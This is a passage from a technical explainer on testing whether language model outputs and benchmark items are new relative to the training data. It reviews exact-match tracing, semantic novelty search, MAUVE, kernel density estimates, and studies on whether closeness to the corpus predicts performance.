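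*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) used the same index to trace the outputs of OLMo, a family of language models from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), back to the training data. For OLMo 2 32B, the index covers 4.6 trillion tokens from all training stages. From each position in an output, OLMoTrace finds the longest match in the corpus. This takes a single search, because the longest match must be with the start of one of the two entries that the text would fall between in the index. In the toy corpus, for example, "the cow" would fall between "the cat" and "the dog saw the cat", so its longest match is "the". The system then discards any match that lies inside a longer one. Tracing a response of 458 tokens, the average length in the paper's benchmark, took about 4.5 seconds.

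OLMoTrace highlights only some of the matches. It multiplies the corpus frequencies of the tokens in each match and keeps the matches with the lowest products. These matches tend to be long or contain rare words. It keeps one match for every 20 tokens in the response, or 23 matches for a response of 458 tokens. The share of highlighted text therefore doesn't measure how much the model copied, and text without highlights may still occur in the corpus.

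A highlighted match can also be a small part of an output that is new as a whole. When an OLMo model solved a problem from AIME, a mathematics competition, Liu and colleagues found one step of its solution, the calculation that there are 210 ways to choose 4 things out of 10, word for word in the post-training data. This match doesn't show that the model had seen the whole solution. Liu and colleagues also warn against concluding that the matched documents caused the output.

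These tools work only for corpora that someone has indexed. In June 2026, infini-gram's *API Endpoint* page listed the full training data of two OLMo 2 models and a related model, OLMoE, as well as public corpora such as DCLM, Dolma, RedPajama, the Pile and C4. Infini-gram mini, a more compact version, covers DCLM, the Pile and seven web crawls from January to July 2025, according to its own *API Endpoint* page. Its DCLM index takes up 7.5 terabytes, compared with about 36 terabytes for the original version, according to infini-gram's *Python Package* page. However, searches with the compact version take seconds instead of milliseconds. Neither search service listed the training data of Olmo 3, which Ai2 released in November 2025. Ai2 promises "full traceability back to training data" in its *Olmo 3* announcement, and the model works with OLMoTrace, according to a passage that the programmer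 Simon Willison quotes on his blog.

### What exact matching misses

Suppose the corpus contains the sentence "A sourdough starter smells of nail varnish when it is hungry, so feed it more often", and the model writes "If your starter gives off a whiff of acetone, it needs more frequent feeding." The two sentences give the same advice but share no two consecutive words, so the output's n-gram novelty relative to that source is 100% for every $n$ above 1. Exact matching at those lengths would score it as no closer to the source than a sentence on an unrelated subject.

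Renaming variables has the same effect on program code. If a model turns `total = price * quantity` into `t = p * q`, the calculation is unchanged, but only the `=` and `*` still match. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on renamed code, scoring it by the average of 1/rank, where rank is the true source's position in the search results. OLMoTrace did better than a rival method, HST, on excerpts of 7 tokens, which rarely contain a renamed variable, but scored 29.7 to 45.3 percentage points lower on excerpts longer than 15 tokens. Renaming broke the matching text in the longer excerpts into short fragments that many programs share, so the true source no longer ranked first.

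An exact match of more than a few words between an output and the training data is good evidence that the wording isn't new, but failing to find one does little to show that the content is new.

### Searching by meaning

To find reworded sources as well, Davydov, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Generation Novelty Through the Lens of Semantic Similarity*, searched complete pretraining corpora by meaning. Their method is a test of *un-attributability*, since it counts an output as new to the extent that nobody can trace its content to a training text. They define the novelty of an output $y$ as

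$$\min_{d\in C}\bigl(1-\cos(\phi(y),\phi(d))\bigr)$$

where $C$ is the corpus and $\phi$ computes the embedding. This is the nearest-neighbour distance from the prompt test, applied to an output and the whole corpus instead of a sample. In practice, they approximate it in four steps:

1. Cut the corpus into segments of 512 tokens, with an overlap of 50 tokens, and embed them.
2. Embed the output and retrieve the 100 nearest segments.
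3. Cut the output into pieces of a fixed length, between 50 and 500 tokens. Compare each piece with the retrieved text using a slower model, ColBERTv2, which compares texts token by token, and keep the highest similarity.
4. Do the same with human text from outside the corpus, then divide each of the output's scores by the median human score for that length.

Dividing by the median human score is necessary because even new human text resembles something in a large corpus, and the degree of resemblance varies with length and subject. If the median human score is 0.50 and a piece of output scores 0.60, the calibrated score is 1.2, so the output is closer to the corpus than typical human text. A calibrated score below 1 means it is farther away. The human text shows how new text scores, unlike the calibration sample in the prompt test, which shows how the corpus's own text scores.

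Davydov and colleagues applied the method to SmolLM and SmolLM2, two families of small language models with public pretraining corpora. They tested versions with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters, both *base models*, which have only been pretrained, and *instruction-tuned* models, which were then fine-tuned to follow instructions. Embedding the corpora took about 8,000 hours on H100 processors, but later searches need little compute.

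In the first experiment, the models continued 1,210 human-written documents, mostly Reddit threads and scientific papers, after reading 1,000 tokens of each. SmolLM's continuations had calibrated scores of about 1, and SmolLM2's were slightly higher. When the models wrote without a document to continue, their text was closer to the corpus. Davydov and colleagues expected this, since a base model with an empty prompt samples directly from what it learned in pretraining. Some of the novelty in the prompted continuations may also have come from the documents. If a held-out document describes an unusual experiment, the model can repeat the details, which makes its output look new.

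Unprompted text also became more novel relative to human text as the pieces got longer, except for the longest pieces from the instruction-tuned SmolLM2 models. The models may combine familiar short passages into less familiar long ones. But long texts can also become incoherent, and we can't distinguish incoherence from new combinations of familiar passages by measuring distance from the corpus.

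### Novelty and nonsense

One way to keep nonsense from counting as novelty is to score quality as well. Padmakumar and colleagues, in *Measuring LLM Novelty As The Frontier Of Original And High-Quality Output* (2025), had GPT-4o rate outputs for story, poetry and problem-solving tasks. They combined this quality score $q$ with n-gram originality $o$ using the harmonic mean:

$$\text{novelty}=\frac{2oq}{o+q}$$

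The harmonic mean is low whenever either score is low. Gibberish with an originality of 1 and a quality of 0.05 gets 0.095, as does a copied masterpiece with the scores reversed, whereas the ordinary average would be 0.525 for both. The two scores therefore need to be reported separately to show which one was low. The combined score also has the weaknesses of n-gram matching, so a good paraphrase can score high.

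Davydov and colleagues instead used tasks where they could check the answers. On GSM8K (math word problems for schoolchildren) and TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions), they counted only correct answers, because a wrong answer can be far from the corpus simply by being wrong. For a third task, rewriting a text, they required a minimum overlap with a reference answer. They couldn't filter the open-ended text in the same way, but they read 50 unprompted outputs from each SmolLM2 model. Removing the incoherent ones, between zero and eight per model, didn't change the trends.

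Relative to their baseline, correct mathematics solutions were closer to the corpus than answers on the other two tasks. Davydov and colleagues attribute this to the small number of ways to write a correct solution. This can't be the whole explanation, because human solutions to the same problems are just as constrained, so dividing by their scores should remove that effect. The baseline was human solutions or answers for the first two tasks, but ordinary human documents for rewriting, and this difference may partly explain how the tasks ranked.

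Instruction tuning made SmolLM2's correct answers more novel on all three tasks, for both model sizes and at every length tested. For the older SmolLM models, the effect was clear only on TruthfulQA. On the rewriting task, instruction tuning moved the larger SmolLM model's shorter pieces closer to the corpus.

However, the searched corpora contain only pretraining data, so text learned in fine-tuning can look new. When asked how many people are in its family, the instruction-tuned SmolLM2 replied that it was an AI without personal experiences. This answer had a calibrated score of 0.52, so it counted as more novel than the human reference, even though Davydov and colleagues describe such behaviour as explicitly taught in fine-tuning. To test whether instruction tuning makes a model more original, a tester would also have to search the fine-tuning data. OLMoTrace searches those data, but finds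 only exact matches.

The correctness filter depends on accurate grading. For a question about what happens if you swallow gum, the instruction-tuned model output a warning about a blockage in the digestive system. TruthfulQA's reference answer is that the gum passes through, but the warning was still graded as correct. Its calibrated score was 0.51, compared with 4.88 for the base model's short reply that swallowing gum isn't harmful. The warning may be far from the corpus partly because it is misleading. The base model's reply is also much shorter, and a close match is easier to find for a short stock sentence than for a paragraph of advice.

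Filtering also changes which questions get compared. On GSM8K, the larger SmolLM2 model gave 394 correct answers before instruction tuning and 649 after, so the second set includes many problems the base model couldn't solve. The smaller instruction-tuned SmolLM model gave only 15. A better comparison would use only the questions both models answered correctly. Davydov and colleagues did this for 149 TruthfulQA questions when they compared their scores with human judgement. One person, who didn't know which model had written which answer, chose the more novel or creative of each pair and agreed with the scores 83% of the time. This is encouraging, although a preference for longer answers could explain much of the agreement.

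### How reliable is the search?

If the search misses a source, the output looks more novel than it is. Davydov and colleagues checked whether 100 candidates were enough by counting how often ColBERTv2 moved a low-ranked candidate to first place. Most of the candidates it placed first had been in the top 20, and they rarely came from ranks 90 to 100. But this check used pieces of 500 tokens, which are nearly as long as whole outputs. The search retrieves candidates once for the whole output, then uses the same candidates for every piece. If a long text about baking contains one sentence copied from a chess manual, all 100 candidates may be about baking, and the copied sentence will seem new.

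They also tested whether a sentence's position within a segment affects the search. They took a sentence from the middle of each of 9,518 documents, shifted the segment boundaries, and searched for the segment that contained it. The right segment usually came first, though it ranked slightly lower on average when the sentence was near the segment's end. This task was easy because the search only had to choose among the handful of segments from one document. A harder check would be to paraphrase known corpus passages and count how often a search of the full corpus finds the originals. The share of misses would show how often the method mistakes a paraphrase for new text.

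The human baseline is another source of error. Davydov and colleagues took the documents for the open-ended experiment from Dolma, a public corpus that wasn't part of the models' pretraining data. But different datasets can contain the same text, since a scientific paper or a popular Reddit post may appear on many websites. If some of the human documents were in the pretraining corpus, the baseline would be too high and the models would look more original than they are. Searching the pretraining corpus for the exact text of the human documents would catch verbatim copies.

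The choice of new text for the baseline can also affect the results. When Davydov and colleagues replaced the TruthfulQA reference answers with other approved answers, the calibrated scores changed considerably. The instruction-tuned models were still more novel than the base models, but the two instruction-tuned SmolLM2 models switched order. Comparisons between models thus seem more reliable than a claim that a model is more original than people, but small differences between models can also depend on the baseline.

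The models were also small, and the results don't show a consistent effect of size. On most of the benchmark comparisons, the smaller SmolLM2 models produced more novel outputs than the larger ones, but when the base models generated text without a prompt, the larger models' text was more novel at every length. Neither result is a good basis for predictions about a model hundreds of times larger.

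### Comparing a whole set of outputs

A tester may instead want to know whether a model's outputs as a whole resemble human writing. This requires comparing two collections, as in the two-sample tests for prompts. MAUVE, which Krishna Pillutla and colleagues introduced in 2021, is a widely used measure. The tester embeds many model outputs and a random sample of human texts, then clusters all the texts together. If the human texts are split evenly between two clusters, recipes and news, their shares are $P=(0.5,\,0.5)$. If 90% of the model's outputs are recipes and the rest are news, the outputs' shares are $Q=(0.9,\,0.1)$.

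MAUVE compares both with a mixture, $R=\lambda P+(1-\lambda)Q$, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,R)=\sum_i P_i\ln\frac{P_i}{R_i}$$

With $\lambda=0.5$, the mixture is $(0.7,\,0.3)$, and the divergences are about 0.09 for the human texts and 0.12 for the model's. The first grows when people write kinds of text that the model rarely produces, and the second grows when the model produces kinds of text that people rarely write. MAUVE repeats the calculation for many values of $\lambda$, converts each divergence into a number between 0 and 1 that is higher for closer matches, and plots the pairs as a curve. The score is the area under this curve, which is 1 if the shares are identical and close to 0 if the two collections have no clusters in common.

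The tester can compare the outputs with the training distribution, instead of human writing in general, by using a random sample of the corpus as the second collection. A sample is enough here because the test compares the shares of common kinds of text and doesn't require finding any particular source.

For the same reason, a high score doesn't show whether a given output is new. A model that recited one of a million memorised human articles at random each time would score close to 1, about the same as a model that wrote new articles with the same mix of subjects and styles. If one output in a thousand were copied or garbled, a cluster's share would change by at most 0.1 percentage points, which is too little to notice.

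## Does closeness to the training data predict performance?

People usually ask whether a prompt is close to the training data because they expect the model to do better if it is, and experiments partly support this. Models tend to predict a text better when their corpus contains many similar texts, and they recall a fact more reliably when it appears often in the corpus. But closeness to the corpus doesn't reliably predict which benchmarks a model will find easier or which questions it will answer correctly.

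Kirchenbauer and colleagues ran an early test of whether closeness to the training data predicts performance, using a full pretraining corpus. Higher density went with better predictions when they estimated density from a text's nearest neighbours. But when they used a random sample, higher density was weakly associated with worse predictions, which should worry anyone who works with random samples.

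### Kernel density estimation

A nearest-neighbour distance depends on a single segment. *Kernel density estimation* (KDE) uses every segment in the corpus but counts close ones more. For a prompt with embedding $x$ and a corpus of $n$ segments with embeddings $x_1,\dots,x_n$, the density is

$$\mathrm{KDE}(x)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}K_h(x,x_i)$$

The *kernel* $K_h$ is 1 for an exact copy and falls towards 0 as the distance grows. The *bandwidth* $h$ sets how fast it falls. With a Gaussian kernel and vectors of length 1, leaving out a constant factor,

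$$K_h(x,x_i)=\exp\left(-\frac{\lVert x-x_i\rVert^2}{2h^2}\right)=\exp\left(-\frac{1-\cos(x,x_i)}{h^2}\right)$$

Suppose a corpus has four segments: an exact copy of the prompt, a related text with a cosine similarity of 0.8, and two unrelated texts with a similarity of 0. With a bandwidth of 0.5, the kernel values are 1, 0.449, 0.018 and 0.018, so the density is 0.37. With a bandwidth of 0.1, the related text's value drops to about two billionths, and the density is 0.25, almost all of it from the copy.

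Adding up 3.5 billion terms for each of 34,042 queries would take too much computing. Kirchenbauer and colleagues therefore approximated the sum for each query:

1. Search the whole corpus for the 1,000 nearest neighbours and average their kernel values, which gives the local part, $z_{\text{near}}$.
2. Draw 10,000 other segments at random from a pool of a million random segments and average their kernel values, which gives the random part, $z_{\text{rand}}$.
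3. Combine the two according to how much of the corpus each represents:

$$z=\frac{k}{n}\,z_{\text{near}}+\frac{n-k}{n}\,z_{\text{rand}},\qquad k=1{,}000,\quad n\approx3.5\text{ billion}$$

The neighbours are few but might matter a lot, so the method counts them exactly and estimates only the rest.

### Leaking test questions on purpose

Before trying this on a pretraining corpus, Kirchenbauer and colleagues ran a fine-tuning experiment in which they could control the density. They picked 1,000 of MMLU's 14,042 test questions and had GPT-4 Turbo paraphrase each one three times. They then mixed exact copies, paraphrases or both into about 100,000 other multiple-choice questions, and fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on each mixture for two passes through the data. Each mixture was small enough for them to compute the density exactly.

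Accuracy on the leaked questions rose with the number of leaks. An exact copy multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 1.9, which would raise a 50% chance to 65%. The regression on density predicted almost the same gain. One copy among 100,000 questions adds about 1/100,000 to the density, which multiplies the odds by about 1.8.

At the bandwidth of 0.1 used in the regression, the density mostly detects copies and very close paraphrases. A paraphrase with a cosine similarity of 0.9 adds only 0.00005 times as much density as an exact copy. Yet the paraphrases clearly helped the model. Three of them multiplied the odds by about 1.8, if the published coefficients follow the usual coding in R, the statistics program that Kirchenbauer and colleagues used.

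They also tried lowering the density by leaving out one of four subject groups of fine-tuning questions at a time, each with 2,000 to 4,000 questions. The density around test questions on the missing subject fell as expected, but the changes in accuracy were small and inconsistent. Leaving out mathematics had a surprisingly large effect on biology questions. Llama 2 had presumably learned a lot about all these subjects in pretraining, so the density of the fine-tuning data alone may be a poor guide to which questions it can answer.

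### Near neighbours in the pretraining corpus

For the pretraining experiment, Kirchenbauer and colleagues used Pythia 6.9B and the Deduplicated Pile. They compared 10,000 random segments of the corpus, the MMLU test questions, and 10,000 questions from OpenOrca, a public collection of instructions with model-written responses. They called the random segments in-distribution and both sets of questions OOD, so "OOD" here means only that a query wasn't drawn from the corpus.

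The table shows the regression estimates of how much the model's perplexity changed when local density rose by 0.1 or the average distance to the ten nearest neighbours fell by 0.1. Local density rises by roughly 0.1 when the neighbours' cosine similarity goes from 0.74 to 0.80.

| Text whose perplexity they measured | Local density up by 0.1 | Distance down by 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Random Pile segments | −6.2 | −4.9 |
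| MMLU questions | no reliable change | −0.85 |
| OpenOrca questions | −0.70 | −0.16 |
| Correct answers to MMLU questions | −5.4 | −1.7 |
| Reference responses in OpenOrca | not reported as significant | not reported as significant |

The relationship between closeness and performance is clearest for random corpus segments. For MMLU questions, it depends on whether you measure closeness by local density or by distance, even though both come from the same neighbour search. The OpenOrca results are also hard to interpret, because the questions vary a lot in length and length affects perplexity. Kirchenbauer and colleagues suspect that this variation hid any effect of density.

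The correlation doesn't show that the neighbours caused the low perplexity. Some texts, such as a table full of zeros, are easy to predict from their own first few lines and also have many close neighbours on the web. One could test this by measuring the same texts' perplexity under a model trained on a corpus that lacks such neighbours. If it were just as low, the neighbours in the Pile could not be the reason.

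Some experiments fine-tune a model on a test text's nearest neighbours just before measuring how well it predicts that text. The predictions improve, which is evidence that neighbours do contain useful information. *Reproducibility Report* (2025) repeats an earlier experiment of this kind, using GPT-2 with 117 million parameters and neighbours from the Pile. With 20 neighbours per text, the average number of bits needed to encode program code from GitHub fell to 51% of its original value. In the earlier experiment, which used 50 neighbours, it fell to 36%. Part of this gain could come from adapting to the format of code, which was largely unfamiliar to GPT-2.

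### Why the random sample gave the wrong trend

Kirchenbauer and colleagues had to report the local and random parts separately, because the local part is negligible in their sum. The 1,000 neighbours are about 3 in 10 million of the corpus's 3.5 billion segments, so even if all of them were exact copies of the query, with a kernel value of 1, they would add only 0.0000003 to the density. With a bandwidth of 0.5, a completely unrelated segment still has a kernel value of $e^{-4}\approx0.018$, and nearly all the segments are unrelated or almost so. Together they contribute about 64,000 times as much as 1,000 exact copies would.

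The neighbours' contribution is also far smaller than the sampling error. Suppose the cosine similarities between a query and random segments have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.1. The average of 10,000 kernel values then has a standard error of about 0.00008, which is nearly 300 times the most the neighbours could add.

A larger sample would reduce this error but wouldn't solve the problem. At this bandwidth, the exact density also consists almost entirely of unrelated text, and the approximation reproduces it faithfully. A narrower bandwidth changes the balance. The next table assumes 1,000 neighbours with a cosine similarity of 0.8 and treats the rest of the corpus as unrelated:

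| Bandwidth | Kernel value of an unrelated segment | Contribution of the neighbours | Which is larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.018 | 0.00000013 | unrelated text, by a factor of 140,000 |
| 0.2 | $1.4\times10^{-11}$ | $1.9\times10^{-9}$ | neighbours, by a factor of 140 |
| 0.1 | $3.7\times10^{-44}$ | $5.9\times10^{-16}$ | neighbours, by a factor of over $10^{28}$ |

The two contributions are equal at a bandwidth of about 0.23. Below that, the neighbours contribute more, but the random sample is of little use because, by the rule of three, 10,000 draws can easily miss any kind of text that makes up less than 0.03% of the corpus. The tester again has to search the whole corpus. Very narrow bandwidths also make the density extremely sensitive to duplicates. At a bandwidth of 0.1, one exact copy counts as much as about 490 million segments with a similarity of 0.8.

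This explains why the total density contained no useful information about neighbours, but it doesn't explain why the random part had a slight trend in the wrong direction. Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest that a text which is closer on average to a collection of random texts is close to nothing in particular. The algebra of averages supports this. If $\bar{y}$ is the average of the sampled vectors $y_1,\dots,y_m$, all of length 1, then

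$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\cos(x,y_i)=x\cdot\bar{y}$$

The average similarity thus depends on the sample only through its average vector. A wide Gaussian kernel behaves much like a plain average of cosines, so the random part mostly measures how close a text is to the centre of the corpus. As in the earlier example with two clusters, there may be hardly any text at the centre. A jumble of names, prices and sentence fragments might land there because it is a little like everything in the corpus, even though it is hard to predict.

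A random sample gives more sensible results if the tester uses the distance to the nearest sampled text instead of the average distance to all of them. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) does this with 10,000 random documents from each of three corpora. With two different embedding models, a set of "specific" prompts was closer to every corpus than a set of "generic" ones, and both were farther away than sentences from other documents in the same corpus, as one would hope. However, these results are averages over large sets of prompts, and the paper uses them to describe the prompts, not to predict how well a model handles each one.

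### Similar benchmarks aren't reliably easier

Yauney, Reif and Mimno (2023), in *Data Similarity is Not Enough to Explain Language Model Performance*, tested the "similarity hypothesis", the common assumption that a task is easier for a model if its data resemble the pretraining data. They began with a case where the hypothesis should hold. They asked Pythia 6.9B whether posts came from a forum about bicycles or one about theoretical computer science, and repeated the test with the posts translated into other languages. The model did best on the English posts, which were most similar to its pretraining data, the mostly English Pile. As they translated a larger share of each post, accuracy declined smoothly along with similarity.

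The pattern disappeared when they compared different tasks. They used the multiple-choice tasks in BIG-bench Lite, a collection of varied tests for language models, and measured similarity to the corpus in several ways, including word frequencies, embeddings and perplexity. They then calculated each measure's *Spearman correlation* with accuracy. This compares how similarity and accuracy rank the tasks, and is 1 if the rankings match, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are reversed. For Pythia, the correlation between accuracy and a task's average similarity to its closest Pile documents was 0.08. For T5 and Flan-T5, both pretrained on C4, the corresponding correlations ranged from −0.26 to 0.14.

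None of the 30 correlations was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests, but the tests could have missed a substantial correlation. The published p-values imply a sample of only about 16 tasks, and with so few, a correlation has to exceed about 0.7 in magnitude to pass the corrected threshold. Flan-T5's accuracy had a correlation of −0.67 with one measure of how much a task's word pairs differ from the corpus. This is in the direction the hypothesis predicts, but it fell short of the threshold. The result for Pythia is compatible with a true correlation of 0.5, so it mainly rules out a very close relationship.

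Because some tasks are harder than others, Yauney and colleagues also compared questions within each task. In every task they examined, the questions Pythia answered correctly had no closer matches in the Pile than the ones it got wrong. The same was true of a T5 model fine-tuned on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks, for both its pretraining and its fine-tuning data.

Their most instructive test reused the forum posts but had the model classify each one as written before or after noon. The posts were still just as similar to the Pile, but accuracy dropped to chance, since the wording of a post about bicycles gives little hint of the time of day.

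Yauney and colleagues don't claim to have disproved the hypothesis. All their benchmarks may be so similar to the corpora that the remaining differences don't matter, and researchers can't learn what makes some tasks easier from a model that does badly on every task. The similarity measures also didn't correlate significantly with each other, so each may rank the tasks differently by similarity to the training data.

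### Counting facts instead of measuring distance

Wang, Antoniades and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization v.s. Memorization*, looked for a more specific kind of closeness. Instead of comparing whole texts, they counted how often a phrase from a question and a phrase from its answer occur in the same document. Suppose 1,000 documents in the corpus contain "capital of Australia", and 600 of them also contain "Canberra". The estimated probability of "Canberra" given "capital of Australia" is then 600/1,000, or 0.6. In general, for a phrase $s^x$ from the question and a phrase $s^y$ from the answer,

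$$P(s^y\mid s^x)=\frac{\text{documents containing both }s^x\text{ and }s^y}{\text{documents containing }s^x}$$

They used an embedding to pick pairs of phrases with related meanings, so that they weren't counting accidental pairs. They then calculated the Spearman correlation between these probabilities and the language model's probabilities for the same answer phrases, which they call *distributional memorization*. It can be high even if the model never copies a sentence, as long as the model tends to give higher probabilities to the answers that are more probable in its corpus.

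For Pythia models trained on the Pile, the correlation was highest on TriviaQA, where it exceeded 0.35 for three-token phrases. It was above 0.25 for MMLU questions that mainly require knowledge, and generally weaker for those that require reasoning. It wasn't significant for translation or for GSM8K's math problems. As the models got larger, the correlation rose on TriviaQA but fell on MMLU, although accuracy improved on both.

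Wang and colleagues conclude that models rely on memorisation for factual questions and on generalisation for reasoning. Other work supports the claim about factual questions. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) reports that a fact's frequency in the corpus strongly predicts whether a model recalls it, across many languages and from early in pretraining.

The second half is less secure because they define generalisation as the opposite of this correlation, which mistakes also lower. The Pythia models solved fewer than 5% of the GSM8K problems, so a weak match with the corpus is poor evidence that they reason. The translation result is more convincing because larger models translated better and also produced more pairs of phrases that never occur together in the Pile.

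Relevant text still mattered on the reasoning tasks. For models above 410 million parameters, performance on all four kinds of task generally rose with the number of matching phrase pairs in the corpus. GSM8K had too few correct answers to compare, so Wang and colleagues measured how similar the model's working was to a reference solution. A model can therefore benefit from related text without reproducing its statistics. Similarly, someone who has read many French and German translations may get better at translating in general, not just at translating the phrases they have seen.

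They also used GPT-4o to rewrite the instructions in a prompt with wording that was either more or less common in the corpus. Pythia 6.9B answered 17% of the TriviaQA questions correctly with common wording and 9% with rare wording. An instruction-tuned OLMo model scored 29% with common wording and 10% with rare wording. On GSM8K, rare wording did better, but for most models the difference was less than one percentage point and accuracy was below 8%. Each task had only one rewritten instruction of each kind, so the TriviaQA gap could also be due to something else about the wording, such as clarity.

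### When does closeness help?

These findings are compatible if closeness helps only when the nearby text contains something the task needs. Predicting a text mostly requires its vocabulary, style and subject matter, which near neighbours share, so density and perplexity are correlated. A trivia question requires one fact, so documents containing that fact should help even if an embedding places them far from the question. Dating a forum post requires information that even thousands of similar posts may not contain. *FictionalQA* (2025), which uses documents about invented events to study what models retain, adds that the conditions for memorising a text word for word may differ from those for memorising its facts.

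Differences in difficulty also make the results harder to interpret. Small Pythia models scored below 10% on MMLU questions with about 150 phrase pairs in the corpus, although guessing would give 25%. Wang and colleagues found that more of those questions involved mathematics or reasoning. Comparing scores on different questions may therefore measure how hard the questions are. Comparing translations of the same posts removes most of this problem, and similarity did predict accuracy in that comparison.

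Segment length may matter too, since Kirchenbauer and colleagues used much shorter segments than Yauney and colleagues. Perplexity and accuracy are also different outcomes. The perplexity of a correct answer can fall slightly without changing the model's choice, so density could affect perplexity on the MMLU answers without affecting accuracy.

Researchers can choose an embedding to suit the task. Kambhatla and colleagues answered test items from MNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, by copying the label of the nearest training example. They got 45.9% right with a general embedding and 89.1% with an embedding from a model fine-tuned on the task, which was almost as high as the fine-tuned model's own score. But the second embedding partly encodes the model's own answer, so items that the model labels alike end up close together. The higher score is therefore weak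 evidence of how much the model learned from each neighbour. *Analyzing Similarity Metrics for Data Selection for Language Model Pretraining* proposes a better test of an embedding for this purpose, checking whether distances between training examples reflect how learning carries over from one to another.

Researchers have more recently studied directly which documents affect an output. A document's *influence* is how much the output would change if the developer removed the document and trained the model again. Retraining for every document would take far too much computation, so researchers estimate the change from the model's gradients, which describe how its predictions respond to small changes in its parameters. Anders, Da Silva Gameiro and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Agreement Between Data-Influence and Data-Similarity to Understand LLM Behavior*, ranked 100,000 training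 documents once by estimated influence on an output and once by similarity, measured with BM25, which counts shared words and gives rare ones more weight.

For OLMo2-1B, the 100 most similar documents and the 100 most influential ones had 11 in common on average. That is far more than the 0.1 expected by chance, but most of the highly similar documents weren't among the most influential. For a question about opening locked doors, the third most similar document was about Scrum, a project management method, and it ranked 9,772nd by influence. The similarity ranking used BM25, which would miss a reworded source that an embedding might find. The influence scores are approximations, and with a cruder estimate the overlap was only 1%.

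### Experiments that change the training data

Yauney and colleagues proposed pretraining models on data chosen to be more or less similar to a task, to test whether similarity causes better performance. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) reports an experiment of this kind with more than 500 models. The researchers embedded ten million documents from a web crawl, ranked them by their closeness to examples from the benchmarks' training sets, and trained a simple classifier to recognise the top tenth. They then used the classifier to select documents from the full crawl, after removing those that overlapped with the test questions.

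Models trained on the selected documents did better on nine of ten benchmarks than models trained on DCLM-Baseline, a well-regarded filtered corpus, which needed 2.1 times as much compute to reach the same accuracy. This is much stronger evidence than a correlation, because the questions stay the same and only the corpus changes. It also shows that closeness can help without near-copies, since even the top-ranked documents had a cosine similarity of only about 0.5 to the benchmark example that ranked them highest.

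The method may partly work by selecting clear, informative text, which would help on any benchmark. Models trained on documents selected for 39 other benchmarks still matched or outperformed the baselines on the original ten. So only part of the gain seems to come from the documents' resemblance to the benchmark being tested. These results don't predict which individual questions a model will get right.

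Results from fine-tuning are mixed. Jayaraman, Fokoue and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Embedding-based Synthetic Data Generation for Complex Reasoning Tasks*, report a strong correlation between accuracy on mathematics problems and the density of the fine-tuning data around them. They then had a larger model write new problems for sparse regions. With 4,500 new examples, one Granite model reached 28.2% accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, compared with 24.0% when they chose the starting examples at random. However, the two methods also generated problems differently, since only one blended pairs of examples. The researchers also measured density on a two- or three-dimensional map made with t-SNE, which tends to even out differences in density, so regions that are sparse on the map may not be sparse in the original embedding.

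*To See is Not to Master* (2026) describes a test in which closeness made hardly any difference. The researchers fine-tuned models on generated examples of how to use an unfamiliar programming library. Performance was nearly identical whether they removed examples at random or removed the closest ones, meaning those that used exactly the same functions as a benchmark task or ranked in the top 5% by similarity to the benchmark. For one model, though, removing the closest examples left 18,346 of about 20,000, presumably all about the same library. The test therefore shows that the closest examples weren't essential, but it doesn't show that related text was useless.

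*Sub-Scaling Laws* (2025) finds that adding data helps less when the training set as a whole is dense, because much of its content is redundant. If this also holds for the text around individual prompts, going from no relevant documents to ten could help more than going from ten thousand to twenty thousand, and a linear correlation between density and accuracy would miss much of the effect.

Model size also matters. In the benchmark-matching experiments, small models did best when trained on the closest 3% of the crawl, but according to the researchers' scaling analysis, keeping the closest 30% is better for models trained with a thousand times as much compute. Larger models seem to gain more from varied text, so a correlation measured on Pythia could be weaker in a much larger model, at least for tasks that don't depend on recalling particular facts.

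## When does the check support a claim of generalisation?

Nearby training text helps a model if it contains something the task needs. A claim of generalisation therefore has to specify which kind of helpful text the training data lacked. Take an exercise from MBPP, a benchmark of short Python problems: given a string of 0s and 1s, find the largest surplus of 0s over 1s in any unbroken stretch. "The model hadn't seen this" could mean any of four things, listed here from weakest to strongest:

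| Claim about the training data | Text that would refute it | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| No copy | The same exercise, word for word | An exact search of the full corpus, for every training stage |
| No close paraphrase | The same exercise in other words or another language | A search of the full corpus by meaning, with someone reading the best matches |
| No item with the same solution | An exercise on finding the stretch of a list with the largest sum | A comparison of solutions, even for problems with little wording in common |
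| No training on this kind of task | Any short Python exercise | A definition of the kind, and a corpus known to contain none of it |

The list exercise in the third row comes from Olmo 3's training data. If each 0 counts as +1 and each 1 as −1, the surplus of 0s in a stretch of the string is the sum of these values, so a model that can solve the list exercise only has to recode the string.

One match in a random sample refutes the corresponding claim. If the sample contains no matches, that shows only that matching text is rare in the corpus. This gives little support to the first three claims, because a single matching text anywhere in the corpus would refute them. It gives more support to the last claim, because a kind of task can make up a share of the corpus large enough for a sample to detect.

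### Searching for items with the same solution

Spiesberger and colleagues searched Olmo 3's training data for semantic duplicates, which are items worded differently from a test item but similar enough that learning to solve them is enough to solve the test item. They embedded the stratified 1% sample of the pretraining data and all the post-training data, then had a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, judge the texts most similar to each test item. They found duplicates for every MBPP problem and for 75.9% of 468 problems from CodeForces, a competitive programming site. An appendix gives 77.5% for CodeForces, apparently because it uses the 100 nearest texts for each problem instead of 100 drawn at random from the nearest 0.1%.

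The paper's data sizes are also inconsistent, which matters because the fraction sampled determines how much the search could miss. According to the text, the search covered 250 to 260 gigabytes, but a table lists the main pretraining corpus as 6.0 terabytes, and 1% of that is only 60 gigabytes. The table probably lists trillions of tokens as terabytes, since the corpus is called "Dolma3_6T-mix". At four bytes per token, six trillion tokens take up 24 terabytes, and 1% of that is 240 gigabytes, so the stated 1% seems right.

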